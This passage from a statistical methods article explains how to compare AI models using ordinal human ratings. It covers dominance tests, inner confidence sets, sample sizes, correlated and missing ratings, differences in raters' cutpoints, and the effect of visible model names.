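All three measures rank A, B and C in the same order, but the status index gives the polarized model the lowest value. Jenkins proves that indices in this family always show more inequality for an even distribution than for a polarized one. An evaluator worried about unpredictable quality would hardly call a model steady if half its outputs were terrible and half excellent, though this ordering may be sensible for social status.

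The average jump index fits that worry better. Some versions let the user give more weight to spread below the median, which suits an evaluator who cares most about failures. However, the index treats each step between categories as equally important. Jenkins notes that, when the categories are numbered consecutively, it equals two indices that he classes as scale-independent. It also equals an index by Allison and Foster divided by the number of categories minus one, and he classes that index as scale-dependent. The scale-independent versions avoid depending on the scale by using only the cumulative shares, but they still weight every cutpoint equally, as the average rating does.

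These indices summarize the ratings and don't measure latent spread. They can therefore rank A and B even though the ratings are compatible with either model having the more variable quality.

### If the cutpoints were known

The comparison would be easier if evaluators knew the cutpoints. Stoye (2010), in *Partial identification of spread parameters*, studies data with known cutpoints, such as surveys that record only each household's income bracket. Because the bracket edges are known, the data limit how spread out a single distribution can be.

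To find the greatest possible spread, Stoye pushes the values in low brackets down to their lower edges and the values in high brackets up to their upper edges. To find the smallest, he pushes everything towards the centre. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and the cutpoints are known to be 4, 15, 40 and 75 for both models. The limits would then be:

| Range | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| 70–20 | 0 to 60 | 60 to 96 |
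| 75–25 | 0 to 60 | 35 to 85 |

C's 70–20 range is wider than A's. A's must be below 60, the distance from c_2 to c_4, and C's must be above 60. The limits on the two models' interquartile ranges overlap, so we can't tell which of those is wider even if we know the cutpoints.

Stoye also shows that fixing a distribution's median can narrow the limits. If A's median quality were known to be 50, its 0.70 quantile would be at least 50 and its 0.20 quantile at most 40, so its 70–20 range would be between 10 and 60.

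With unknown cutpoints, A's 70–20 range and C's could each be any positive number. The two can still be ranked because both are compared with the same unknown distance, c_4 − c_2. Stoye's method also gives limits for the variance and the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, but those depend on the numbers assigned to quality, not only on their order.

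## How many ratings are needed

So far, we have treated the shares for A, B and C as exact. A real evaluation has only a sample of ratings, and another sample from the same models would give somewhat different shares. If 1,000 independent ratings of each model gave the shares in the table, an evaluator could say with 95% confidence that A is better than B at about 7% of quantiles, compared with 31% if the shares were exact. With 300 ratings per model, an evaluator using the same method couldn't confirm that A is better at any quantile, although a different test would still support A's ordinal dominance over B.

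### The inner confidence set

A is better than B at every quantile between F_A(j) and F_B(j), but a sample gives only estimates of those two endpoints. Kaplan and Zhao therefore trim the estimated range at both ends to get an *inner confidence set*, which lies inside the true set of quantiles with a stated probability. This differs from an ordinary confidence interval, which is made wide enough to contain the true value.

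Their Method 3.1 has three steps. F now stands for a share in the sample, n for the number of ratings per model, and z for a multiplier that depends on the confidence level.

1. For each category j from 1 to 4, calculate an upper limit for A's share: U_A(j) = F_A(j) + z·√(F_A(j)·(1 − F_A(j))/n).
2. Calculate a lower limit for B's share: L_B(j) = F_B(j) − z·√(F_B(j)·(1 − F_B(j))/n).
3. Keep the quantiles in (U_A(j), L_B(j)] if U_A(j) is below L_B(j). Otherwise, keep nothing for that category.

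If all eight limits are correct, each range that remains starts above A's true share and ends below B's, so it lies inside the true range. All eight limits must therefore be correct at once with probability 0.95. Kaplan and Zhao assume that the two samples are independent, so they require each model's four limits to hold together with probability √0.95, or about 0.9747.

The simplest way to choose z is a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error equally among the limits. Each of A's four limits may then be wrong with probability 0.0253/4, or 0.0063, which gives a z of 2.49. The four errors partly overlap, because a sample with too many 1s also tends to have too many ratings of 2 or lower. Kaplan and Zhao account for this overlap by simulating how the limits vary together, which gives a slightly smaller z.

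| Cutpoint | A's upper limit, n = 1,000 | B's lower limit, n = 1,000 | Quantiles kept | A's upper limit, n = 300 | B's lower limit, n = 300 | Quantiles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_1 | 0.055 | 0.059 | (0.055, 0.059] | 0.068 | 0.041 | none |
| c_2 | 0.178 | 0.197 | (0.178, 0.197] | 0.201 | 0.169 | none |
| c_3 | 0.439 | 0.481 | (0.439, 0.481] | 0.471 | 0.448 | none |
| c_4 | 0.784 | 0.790 | (0.784, 0.790] | 0.812 | 0.765 | none |

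With the same shares, the set is empty until there are about 420 ratings per model, when it first includes a few quantiles around the third cutpoint. It adds quantiles around the second cutpoint at about 590 ratings and around the other two at about 850. Above 850 ratings, the set covers a fraction 0.31 − 7.6/√n of the distribution, where n is the number of ratings per model, so even 10,000 ratings per model would confirm only 23% of quantiles.

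An empty set means that the sample is too small for this method to identify any quantile at which A is better, not that the models are equally good.

### Asking for less

An evaluator can use fewer ratings by deciding beforehand to look at fewer cutpoints. Suppose the evaluator only wants to know whether an output is acceptable, and c_3 is the cutpoint that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. Each model then needs one limit instead of four, and z falls to 1.95. With 300 ratings per model, the inner confidence set becomes (0.455, 0.464], which is small but no longer empty.

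The evaluator can also test a single quantile. To show that A is better at the 0.45 quantile, the evaluator has to show that fewer than 45% of A's outputs lie at or below c_3 and that at least 45% of B's do. The sample shares are 40% and 52%, which are 5 and 7 points from the threshold, so about 260 ratings per model are enough to establish each claim at the 5% level. Showing that A's median is higher takes about 1,700 ratings per model, because B's 52% is only 2 points above 50%.

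Kaplan and Zhao had the same problem in their study of men's mental health during the Great Recession. The 90% inner confidence set was empty because they had 25 categories and about 1,100 men per year. When they merged the categories into five groups of five, the set became [0.120, 0.121]. When they instead merged categories 1 to 12 into one group and 19 to 25 into another, and kept the six in between separate, the set consisted of five short ranges between 0.102 and 0.208.

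Finer scales could rank more quantiles, but their extra cutpoints widen the confidence limits. With Bonferroni limits at the 90% level, 24 cutpoints require a z of 2.86, compared with 2.23 for four. Merging categories lowers z but also removes cutpoints at which the groups might differ. The evaluator has to choose the grouping before seeing the data, because someone who tries several groupings and reports the best one no longer has 90% confidence in it. Kaplan and Zhao had substantive reasons for their second grouping. Scores of 1 to 12 help to predict serious mental illness, and few men scored in that range, while scores of 19 and above indicate fairly good mental health.

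Their paper also gives inner confidence sets for spread. For A and C, an evaluator who chose the second and fourth cutpoints in advance would need two limits per model, with a z of 2.24. With 1,000 ratings each, C's interquantile range is wider for any lower quantile in (0.175, 0.191] paired with any upper quantile in (0.635, 0.719]. These pairs include the 70–18 range but not the 70–20 range, although the models could be ranked on both if the shares were known exactly.

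To search all pairs of cutpoints, the evaluator needs two-sided limits, and z rises to 2.73. The lower quantile must then be in (0.057, 0.074] or (0.181, 0.184], and the upper quantile in (0.642, 0.713]. Kaplan and Zhao acknowledge that this method may be more conservative than necessary.

### Dominance as the hypothesis to reject

A test of ordinal dominance only has to determine which model has the smaller share of ratings at or below each cutpoint, so it doesn't have to identify quantiles. The usual approach starts from the null hypothesis that one model dominates the other, and rejects it if the supposedly better model does clearly worse at any cutpoint.

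C does worse than B only at c_1, by two percentage points. With 1,000 ratings of each model, that gap is 1.56 standard errors, but a Bonferroni test over all four cutpoints would require 2.24 to find a significant difference.

That requirement is stricter than necessary. C is 6 standard errors ahead at c_3 and 11 ahead at c_4, so sampling error is very unlikely to produce a false violation at either cutpoint. *Moment selection* tests therefore concentrate, roughly speaking, on the cutpoints where the models are close, which lowers the threshold for rejection. If only c_1 and c_2 remain, the Bonferroni requirement falls from 2.24 to 1.96, and the two-point gap would be significant with about 1,570 ratings per model instead of about 2,050. Kaplan and Zhao use a refined moment selection test by Andrews and Barwick.

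Failing to reject dominance is weak evidence for it. With only 100 ratings of each model and the usual shares, A's leads are 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.2 standard errors. The test doesn't reject A's dominance over B, because all four leads are positive. But it doesn't reject B's dominance over A either, because none reaches the critical value of 2.24. Treating non-rejection as support would therefore imply that each model dominates the other.

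### Non-dominance as the hypothesis to reject

Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, argue for making non-dominance the null hypothesis, instead of dominance, when the goal is to establish dominance. Rejecting the null that A does not dominate B leaves dominance as the only possibility. This test can never establish non-dominance, so it complements the test whose null is dominance. Both tests may fail to reject their null hypotheses when the models are close at one cutpoint and far apart at the others.

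The simplest test of this kind is an *intersection–union test*. It calculates a t statistic at each cutpoint, the difference between the two shares divided by its standard error:

t(j) = (F_A(j) − F_B(j)) / √([F_A(j)·(1 − F_A(j)) + F_B(j)·(1 − F_B(j))]/n)

The test supports A's dominance at the 5% level only if all four values are below −1.645. It needs no correction for testing four cutpoints. If A does not dominate B, then A's true share is at least as large as B's at some cutpoint, and the test at that cutpoint has at most a 5% chance of wrongly favouring A. Requiring the same result at the other three cutpoints cannot increase that chance.

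With 300 ratings per model, the results for A and B are:

| Cutpoint | A's share minus B's | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_1 | −0.04 | 0.019 | −2.1 |
| c_2 | −0.08 | 0.032 | −2.5 |
| c_3 | −0.12 | 0.040 | −3.0 |
| c_4 | −0.07 | 0.033 | −2.1 |

All four pass, so the data support ordinal dominance. They don't support latent dominance, which even exact shares could not establish for these models.

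The inner confidence set was empty for the same 300 ratings because it requires much larger gaps than the intersection–union test. At c_3, the sample gap is 0.12, which exceeds the 0.066 required by the test but not the 0.142 required by the confidence set. Part of the difference comes from z, which is 2.49 for the confidence set and 1.645 for the test. The rest arises because the confidence set adds the two models' standard errors together, to allow for A's share being too low and B's being too high at the same time. The test uses the standard error of the difference, which is smaller because two independent errors rarely both reach their worst values.

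The two results are consistent. The test supports the conclusion that A's true share at c_3 is smaller than B's, and therefore that A is better at some quantiles between the two shares. It doesn't show where those shares are, so it can't establish whether A is better at the 0.45 quantile, for example. The confidence set checks all four cutpoints, and 300 ratings are too few for it to identify any quantile at which A is better.

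An evaluator planning a study should also consider how likely it is to pass at all four cutpoints. If the table gives the true shares, the probability is about 40% with 300 ratings per model, 80% with 600, and 97% with 1,000.

The same approach works for spread. Abul Naga and colleagues test the null hypothesis that one distribution is not a median-preserving spread of the other, and reject it only if every inequality in the definition passes. In their example, happiness among Americans was more spread out in 1972 (1,606 people) than in 2002 (1,369 people), and the weakest inequality passed by 1.91 standard errors. In simulations, this simple test usually did about as well as more elaborate ones, but it could reject too often when the samples were very small or very unequal in size.

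### Very rare ratings

Davidson and Duclos prove that no sample is large enough to establish that one continuous distribution dominates another over their whole range, because near either end both CDFs are too close to 0 or 1 to separate. Ratings avoid this problem in principle because they have only a few cutpoints to check. But a similar problem appears when models improve and bad ratings become rare. If 1s made up 0.5% of A's ratings and 1% of B's, the first cutpoint alone would require about 1,600 ratings per model.

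The formulas can also give misleading limits when a category has few or no ratings. If none of A's 100 ratings is a 1, the estimated standard error at c_1 is zero, and Method 3.1 would set the upper limit for A's share of 1s at 0%. An exact limit, calculated from the probability of seeing no 1s in 100 ratings, is 4.9% at the same confidence level. An evaluator can use exact limits in such cases. Davidson and Duclos also found that resampling methods could make tests much more reliable than the normal approximation.

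### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability of dominance directly. Kaplan and Zhao start from a uniform prior, which treats every set of category shares as equally likely. They then draw many sets of shares from the posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the ratings. The fraction of draws in which one group has ordinal dominance estimates the probability, which is about 0.96 for A and B with 300 ratings each. *Exact Bayes Factors for the Comparison of Multinomial Distributions* (Ligtvoet, 2019) derives exact expressions that make simulation unnecessary.

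The Bayesian result is slightly less favourable to A than the intersection–union test, with a posterior probability of about 0.04 that A does not dominate, compared with a p-value of 0.02. The test depends only on the weakest cutpoint, but the Bayesian calculation adds up the chances of a violation at all four. Kaplan and Zhao note that the disagreement can go the other way when dominance is the null hypothesis, and the frequentist test then tends to favour the null more than the Bayesian test does.

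*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) instead uses Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. It compares four hypotheses: no difference, a constant shift of a normal curve, dominance, and no restriction. The Bayes factor for dominance against no restriction is the posterior probability of dominance divided by its prior probability. The posterior probability can't exceed 1, so this Bayes factor can't exceed 1 divided by the prior probability, however much data there is.

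That ceiling is 5 with five categories and a uniform prior, because the prior probability that A dominates B is exactly 1/5. With 300 ratings, the Bayes factor is already 4.8. Schnuerch and colleagues use a different prior, but their results show the same pattern. About 5,100 Republicans rated how Donald Trump and their state officials had responded to the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Bayes factor for dominance against no restriction was about 7. Dividing all the counts by ten reduced it only to about 4.

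Evidence against dominance has no such ceiling. Among all 11,000 or so respondents, Trump got more of both the best and the worst ratings, much as C does compared with A. The data favoured no restriction over dominance by hundreds of orders of magnitude, but a tenth of the data favoured it by a factor of only about 8. Because evidence for dominance does have a ceiling, an evaluator who sees a Bayes factor of 5 in its favour should check the maximum possible value before calling the evidence modest.

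### When models share prompts and raters

Kaplan and Zhao assume that the two samples are independent, which suits surveys of different people. In AI evaluation, the same raters usually judge both models' answers to the same prompts, so a hard prompt or a strict rater lowers both models' ratings.

The evaluator can easily adapt their method by allowing each model's set of limits a 2.5% chance of error instead of multiplying probabilities. The total chance of error is then at most 5%, however the samples are related. Each set of limits has to hold with probability 0.975 instead of 0.9747, which raises z from 2.493 to 2.498. With 1,000 ratings, the four ranges for A and B stay the same to three decimal places.

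The intersection–union test can benefit from giving both models the same prompts. If the models tend to do badly on the same prompts, the difference between their shares varies less than it would with separate prompts. Suppose the correlation between "A's output got a 1" and "B's output got a 1" across prompts is 0.3. With 300 prompts and one rating of each output, the t value at c_1 improves from −2.1 to −2.4. To get this improvement, the evaluator calculates the difference on each prompt and then calculates the standard error from those differences. The inner confidence set doesn't benefit because it sets limits for each model separately.

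Repeated ratings are a more serious problem. Three ratings of the same output are not three independent pieces of evidence about a model, since a bad output will probably get low ratings from everyone. If each output gets m ratings and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of a share is larger than it would be for independent ratings by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

If the 300 ratings of each model come from 100 prompts with three raters each, and ρ is 0.4, the factor is 1.8 and the ratings are equivalent to about 167 independent ones. If we ignore any gain from shared prompts, the four t values become −1.5, −1.9, −2.2 and −1.6. The first and last no longer pass, so the results no longer support dominance. With this correlation, 100 prompts can't provide the equivalent of more than 250 independent ratings, however many people rate each output, so new prompts are usually a better use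 of the raters' time.

Ratings by the same person are also correlated. If ten people each rate 100 outputs per model, even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's ratings inflates the variance about sixfold, so the 1,000 ratings per model are only as informative as about 170 independent ones. When everyone rates both models, much of the variation between people cancels out in the difference between the models. This again helps the test but not the confidence set.

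Kaplan and Zhao's Assumption 3.2 allows some clustered data of this kind if the shares are approximately normal and the evaluator can estimate their variances consistently. In practice, the evaluator needs standard errors clustered by both prompt and rater, and enough prompts and raters to estimate them. Three raters are too few to show how much raters in general differ, so the evaluator can draw conclusions only about how those three people would rate further outputs.

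### Missing ratings

Raters skip items for reasons that may depend on quality. For example, they may give up on a long, confusing answer that they would have rated 1. If a share m of a model's ratings is missing for unknown reasons, the true F(j) is lowest if every missing rating would have been above j, and highest if every one would have been j or lower. *Ordinal Distributional Change and Conservative Transition Benchmarks* (Tabri, 2026) gives these limits, which are always m apart.

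If a share m of each model's ratings is missing, the worst case for A is that all of its missing ratings would have been 1s and none of B's would have been. A's share of 1s is then 0.04·(1 − m) + m and B's is 0.08·(1 − m). Even with no sampling error, A stays ahead at this cutpoint only if m is below 3.8%. A could stay ahead with more missing ratings at the other cutpoints, where its lead is larger.

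Tabri's own example has much less missing data. In two surveys in Lebanon, 12 of 1,500 people and 6 of 2,399 people did not answer a question about how often their families received money from relatives abroad. Even in the worst case, the share receiving money every month rose by at least 6.1 percentage points between the surveys, and the share receiving any rose by at least 15.1.

Tabri also sums the absolute differences between the two ordinal CDFs. This sum is 0.31 for A and B. For Lebanon, allowing only for missing answers, it was between 0.345 and 0.377. Allowing for sampling error as well widened the interval to between 0.240 and 0.477, so sample size mattered much more than the missing answers.

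Fakih, Makdissi and colleagues (2022) build the same worst-case limits into a test of dominance in *A stochastic dominance test under survey nonresponse*. They acknowledge that such limits are often too wide to be useful, but they still found convincing evidence that confidence in most Lebanese public institutions fell between 2013 and 2016. Evaluators of AI models can avoid part of the problem by recording why a rating is missing. For example, they can decide in advance to count a failure to produce an answer as a 1.

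### How large human evaluations are

Evaluations have often been far smaller than these calculations require. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined 117 comparisons on Likert scales from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference on language processing. Raters judged 100 or fewer items in 69% of the comparisons and more than 200 in only 18%. Three ratings per item was typical, though the papers didn't report the number for a third of the experiments.

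Card and colleagues then simulated such experiments, using several large sets of ratings to estimate how much items and raters vary. They calculated each design's *power*, the probability that it detects a real difference in average rating. The usual target is 80%. With the amount of variation found in most of their datasets, 100 items and three raters reached that target only if the difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A's lead over B is 0.08 on that scale. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took at least 10 ratings per item.

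These figures are for comparing averages. Ordinal dominance is harder to establish because the comparison has to hold at every cutpoint. Card and colleagues recommend larger samples and especially more raters per item, which makes sense when a study has only three raters and they differ a lot.

More recent evaluations don't seem much larger. Mei and colleagues found a median of 170 rated samples and three annotators. If that means 170 outputs per model with one rating each, A's t values would be −1.6, −1.9, −2.2 and −1.6, just short of supporting dominance. If all three annotators rated every output and their ratings had a correlation of 0.4, the 510 ratings would be equivalent to about 280 independent ones. The same shares would then pass at every cutpoint, but only a little over a third of studies that size would produce this result.

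## Raters who use the scale differently

Some raters give a 5 to any answer without mistakes, while others save it for answers that could hardly be better. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) uses age to illustrate this problem. If a survey asked people whether they were middle-aged or elderly, "elderly" might start at 40 in a country with a low life expectancy and much later in a rich one, so the same answer would mean different ages in the two countries.

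When we compare two models, A and B, cutpoints that differ between raters do much less harm than cutpoints that differ between models. A rater who is equally strict with A and B lowers both models' ratings. But if raters are stricter with B than with A, B can get lower ratings even if its outputs are just as good.

Surveys have trouble separating real differences between groups from differences in how they use the scale, because each person rates only their own life. Groups that use the scale differently have different cutpoints. King and colleagues quote Amartya Sen's example of Kerala, which has the highest literacy and longevity in India but also the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar has very poor medical facilities but one of the lowest rates of reported illness, so self-reports make it look healthier than Kerala.

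Evaluators can avoid this problem by having every rater score outputs from both models, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which output. Each rater then applies the same cutpoints to both models, so the mix of strict and lenient standards is the same for both. Random order matters because raters' standards may change as they work. If they rated all of A's outputs first, they might judge B's by different standards.

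Even in random order, seeing both answers to a prompt one after the other can affect how raters score them. A mediocre answer may look worse next to an excellent one, and B's answers would always appear next to A's. The evaluator can avoid this by showing each rater only one model's answer to each prompt.

### What still holds when ratings are pooled

Evaluators usually pool the ratings from all raters. Write w_r for the share of ratings that come from rater r, which has to be the same for both models, and c_(r,j) for that rater's cutpoint j. If the evaluator assigns outputs to raters at random, then

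F_A(j) = Σ_r w_r·F\*_A(c_(r,j))

When raters have different cutpoints, F_A(j) is an average of the heights of A's latent curve at several quality levels, one for each rater, rather than the height at a single level as it was with common cutpoints. Goff (2022) derives a more general version in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, for populations whose cutpoints vary continuously.

If A has latent dominance over B, then F\*_A is no higher than F\*_B at any rater's cutpoint, so its average across raters is no higher either. Latent dominance still implies ordinal dominance in the pooled ratings, and a single violation of ordinal dominance still rules out latent dominance. For example, we can still conclude that neither A nor C is better throughout, even if every rater has different cutpoints.

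If the pooled CDF F_A(j) is below F_B(j), at least one rater must have a cutpoint with a smaller share of A's outputs than of B's at or below it. So A is better at some quantile, although we can't tell which one from the pooled ratings, and B can't have latent dominance over A.

### Where pooling goes wrong

Suppose two raters each provide half of the ratings and decide only whether an output is acceptable. The figures below are invented.

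| Share of outputs rejected | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Second model | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The ratings show that the first model is better up to the 0.40 quantile and that the second is better from 0.60 to 0.90. At the 0.48 quantile, both models' outputs lie between the two raters' cutpoints, so either could be better. If the cutpoints are at 40 and 60, for example, the first model's output could have a quality of 42 and the second's 58. If we treated the pooled shares as coming from one cutpoint, we would conclude without enough evidence that the first model is better at quantiles from 0.45 to 0.50.

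Pooling ratings can mislead even when the raters agree on which model is ahead. In the next table, a lenient rater and a strict rater both put A ahead of B at every cutpoint, and averaging their figures gives the rows for A and B used so far.

| Model and rater | F(1) | F(2) | F(3) | F(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| A, strict | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| B, lenient | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
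| B, strict | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Kaplan and Zhao's quantile theorem assumes fixed cutpoints, so we can apply it to each rater separately. Together, their ratings show that A is better at quantiles 0.02–0.04, 0.06–0.15, 0.21–0.42, 0.50–0.62, 0.65–0.74 and 0.85–0.90. These ranges cover 58% of the distribution, compared with 31% for the pooled ratings. Coverage is higher because two raters with different standards have eight cutpoints between them, which has the same effect as a finer scale. The raters can differ in strictness, but they must agree on which outputs are better.

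The ranges are also in different places. Of the 31 percentage points that seemed to be ranked when the ratings were pooled, only 8 still are. The 0.45 quantile and everything between 0.75 and 0.82 are no longer ranked.

The pooled range at a cutpoint is safe if every rater finds A ahead there and the raters' ranges overlap or touch, because the combined ranges then have no gaps and contain the pooled range. At the third cutpoint, both raters put A ahead by 12 percentage points, so the pooled range would be safe if their shares for A differed by at most 12 points, but the shares differ by 20.

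The difference in average rating can still be read as the share of quantiles at which the ratings establish that A is better, averaged over the raters. That share is 29% for the lenient rater and 33% for the strict one. Their average is 31%, which matches the pooled difference of 0.31.

For spread, pooling can even point to the wrong model. Here are two more invented models, rated on a three-category scale:

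| Ordinal CDF | Lenient, F(1) | Lenient, F(2) | Strict, F(1) | Strict, F(2) | Pooled, F(1) | Pooled, F(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.325 | 0.635 |
| Second model | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The first model has the wider 70–20 range. It is worse than the second model at quantiles from 0.10 to 0.30, based on the lenient rater's ratings, and better at quantiles from 0.60 to 0.80, based on the strict rater's. When the ratings are pooled, the second model appears to vary more because it has more ratings in both the lowest and the highest category.

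### Analyzing raters separately

Analyzing each rater separately avoids these errors but takes many more ratings. With the shares in the original table, the inner confidence set for A and B was empty until each model had about 420 ratings. Each rater would need to give roughly that many per model, and more if the evaluator wants the results for all raters to hold at once. Ten people who each rate 100 outputs per model would fall far short, even though they give 1,000 ratings per model in total.

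A compromise is to group raters with similar cutpoints and pool the ratings within each group. The evaluator should form the groups using a separate set of outputs. Otherwise, a rater who happened to get several bad outputs could end up in the strict group. The evaluator could instead use a statistical model that describes each rater's severity with a single number. This needs fewer ratings but assumes more about how raters differ.

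### What ratings show about improvements

Goff's main results concern the effect of a change on the people or things being rated. His example compares lottery winners with people who played and lost. Because chance decides who wins, strict and lenient reporters should be equally common in both groups. If winning also doesn't change how people use the scale, the comparison is informative about happiness. Goff allows any differences in how people turn their happiness into an answer, as long as nobody gives a lower answer when they become happier.

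We can apply this to AI by treating a switch from model B to model A as the change. Let Δ be the resulting improvement in quality on a prompt, which is negative if A's answer is worse. Goff's Theorem 2 then becomes

F_A(j) − F_B(j) = −E[f̄_j·Δ]

E is the average over prompts and raters. The weight f̄_j is never negative and depends on how many of B's outputs are close enough to a rater's cutpoint that an improvement of size Δ would move them across it. Improvements that don't cross a cutpoint don't change the ratings.

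If A is at least as good as B on every prompt, B can't get higher ratings than A, except through sampling error. But if A is better on some prompts and worse on others, the ratings don't determine which model is better on average. For example, A's answers might be much better than B's on 90% of prompts but still fall in the same rating categories, and slightly worse on the other 10% but fall in lower categories. A would then get lower ratings even though its answers are much better on average.

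Goff also examines whether ratings can show which of two changes has the larger effect. If both changes are gradual, their effects on the average rating have the same weights, so the ratio of the effects is meaningful. An evaluator could therefore compare the effects of slightly longer reasoning and slightly longer answers. For all-or-nothing changes, such as switching models, the weights are different.

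The difference in weights may not matter much in practice. Goff proves that if each person's cutpoints are evenly spaced, there are many categories, and some further conditions hold, comparing an all-or-nothing change with a gradual one exaggerates the former by at most a factor of two. In his simulations with normally distributed happiness, the distortion was about 2% for an effect of half a standard deviation and about a factor of two for an effect of five standard deviations, a size he considers implausibly large.

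### When raters treat the models differently

All of these results require raters to apply the same overall mix of cutpoints to both models. Individual raters can still use different cutpoints for each model if the differences cancel out across raters, because Goff's results depend on the mix and not on each person's consistency. The results can be wrong if raters are generally stricter with one model.

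A finding that A is better is conservative if raters were stricter with A, but could be spurious if they were more lenient.

Without assuming a shape for the latent distributions, we can calculate how much leniency would erase A's lead. At the third cutpoint, A is 12 percentage points ahead of B, so its lead there disappears only if leniency raised at least 12% of A's outputs from a 3 or lower to a 4 or higher. At the first cutpoint, its lead disappears if leniency raised 4% of A's outputs from a 1 to a 2 or higher.

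The table applies Lindeboom and van Doorslaer's classification of reporting differences to a comparison in which A appears better than B.

| B's cutpoints compared with A's | Type of difference | Finding that A is better at a quantile | Finding that one model has a wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Homogeneous reporting | Holds | Holds |
| All lower by the same amount | Index shift | Holds, and may understate A's lead | Holds on the scale where the shift is constant |
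| All higher by the same amount | Index shift | May be spurious | Holds on the scale where the shift is constant |
| Moved by different amounts | Cut-point shift | Holds where B's cutpoint is no higher than A's | Not guaranteed |

Kaplan and Zhao expect people in a worse position to have lower standards. There may be no similar pattern in AI evaluation, because raters might judge a model they expect to be good either more harshly or more leniently.

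### Visible model names

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how expectations affect users' opinions of a model. They assigned each of 162 Americans one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Each participant first saw a page introducing a model from the same family. A third were introduced to the model they would actually use, another third to a stronger one, and the rest to a weaker one. Everyone then used their assigned model to generate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny meanings for acronyms.

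Participants who expected a stronger model rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5 on average before using it, compared with 3.96 among those who expected a weaker one. This 0.25 gap is close to A's lead of 0.31 over B. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79. The gaps narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model participants actually used, and what they had been told had no significant effect on it.

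Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's opinion. On a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, its association with whether the model had met expectations was 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence. Its associations with the quality of the work were −0.01 and 0.11, and neither was significant. They conclude that users' ratings reflect expectations at least as much as the model itself.

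This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the analysis predicts changes in opinion, not final ratings. A strong model that was described accurately could get high ratings both before and after use, so its performance would justify the rating without changing it. The measure of quality was also noisy. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. That noise makes a real relationship harder to detect, although the same scores did show the differences between models.

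The experiment is still a good reason to hide model names. If users rate a famous model higher because of its reputation, its lead over an unknown model could be spurious, while a lead for the unknown model would understate the real difference. The bias may reverse if users are asked whether the model met their expectations, because they expect more of a famous model. In the experiment, opinions fell among people who had expected a stronger model and rose among those who had expected a weaker one.

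Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring users' expectations and adjusting for them. They note that hiding the name doesn't help if users can recognize a model from its output. An evaluator could check for this by asking raters at the end to guess which model wrote each answer. If the raters guess no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to have affected the ratings.

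### Separate raters and changing standards

If different people rate each model, differences between the people can look like differences between the models. Goff illustrates this with simulated data in which higher income slightly reduces happiness, but people with higher incomes tend to say they are satisfied at a lower level of happiness than others do. In a regression on 10,000 simulated people, higher income appears to make people more satisfied, the opposite of its true effect. The same could happen if a company's staff rated its own model while hired raters judged a competitor's.

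Assigning raters to models at random prevents systematic differences between the two groups, but with few raters, chance differences can still be large. The lenient and strict raters above put 30% and 50% of A's outputs at or below the third cutpoint, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If other raters vary this much and three people rate each model, the chance difference between the two groups' shares has a standard deviation of about 8 points, while A's lead is 12 points. With 30 people per model, the standard deviation falls to about 2.6 points. Having everyone rate both models removes most of this variation.

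Raters' standards may also change over time. Raters used to better models may expect more from a 5. Comparing a new model's ratings with an old model's earlier ratings would then understate the improvement, and could make it look as if models had stopped improving when they hadn't. Kaplan and Zhao consider constant cutpoints most plausible when the same group is rated at two times close together. Evaluators can avoid assuming constant cutpoints by having today's raters judge the old model's saved outputs, mixed in with the new model's.

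### Tests for common cutpoints

Bond and Lang tested whether groups of survey respondents used the same cutpoints. They needed at least four response categories, because with only three, a normal curve's mean and spread can fit each group's answers perfectly whether or not the cutpoints differ. With four, they set each group's first two cutpoints at 0 and 1 and tested whether the third was the same for every group.

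In European data on life satisfaction, a test rejected the hypothesis that men of different ages share the same cutpoints between response categories at the 5% level. It rejected common cutpoints across years within the same country much more decisively. But the test assumes that happiness is normally distributed in every group on a single numerical scale, so a rejection could also mean that this assumption is wrong.

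We can do the same calculation for the three invented models:

| Model | First cutpoint | Second cutpoint | Third cutpoint | Fourth cutpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2.10 | 3.40 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2.18 | 3.48 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.92 | 3.01 |

If these shares are exact, the models can't all have normally distributed quality and the same cutpoints. In a survey, we couldn't tell which assumption had failed. But if raters judged the models blind and had similar standards, the evaluator could attribute the discrepancy to the shape of the quality distributions.

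The test also can't detect some of the most important differences. If raters were stricter with B by the same amount at every cutpoint, setting the first two cutpoints at 0 and 1 would hide the shift and make B's quality appear lower.

Lindeboom and van Doorslaer could look for such shifts because they had a more objective health index. Kaplan and Zhao argue that if those tests wrongly assume a normal distribution, they would tend to reject common cutpoints even when the cutpoints are the same. That makes the finding that cutpoints did not differ by income, education or language more credible.

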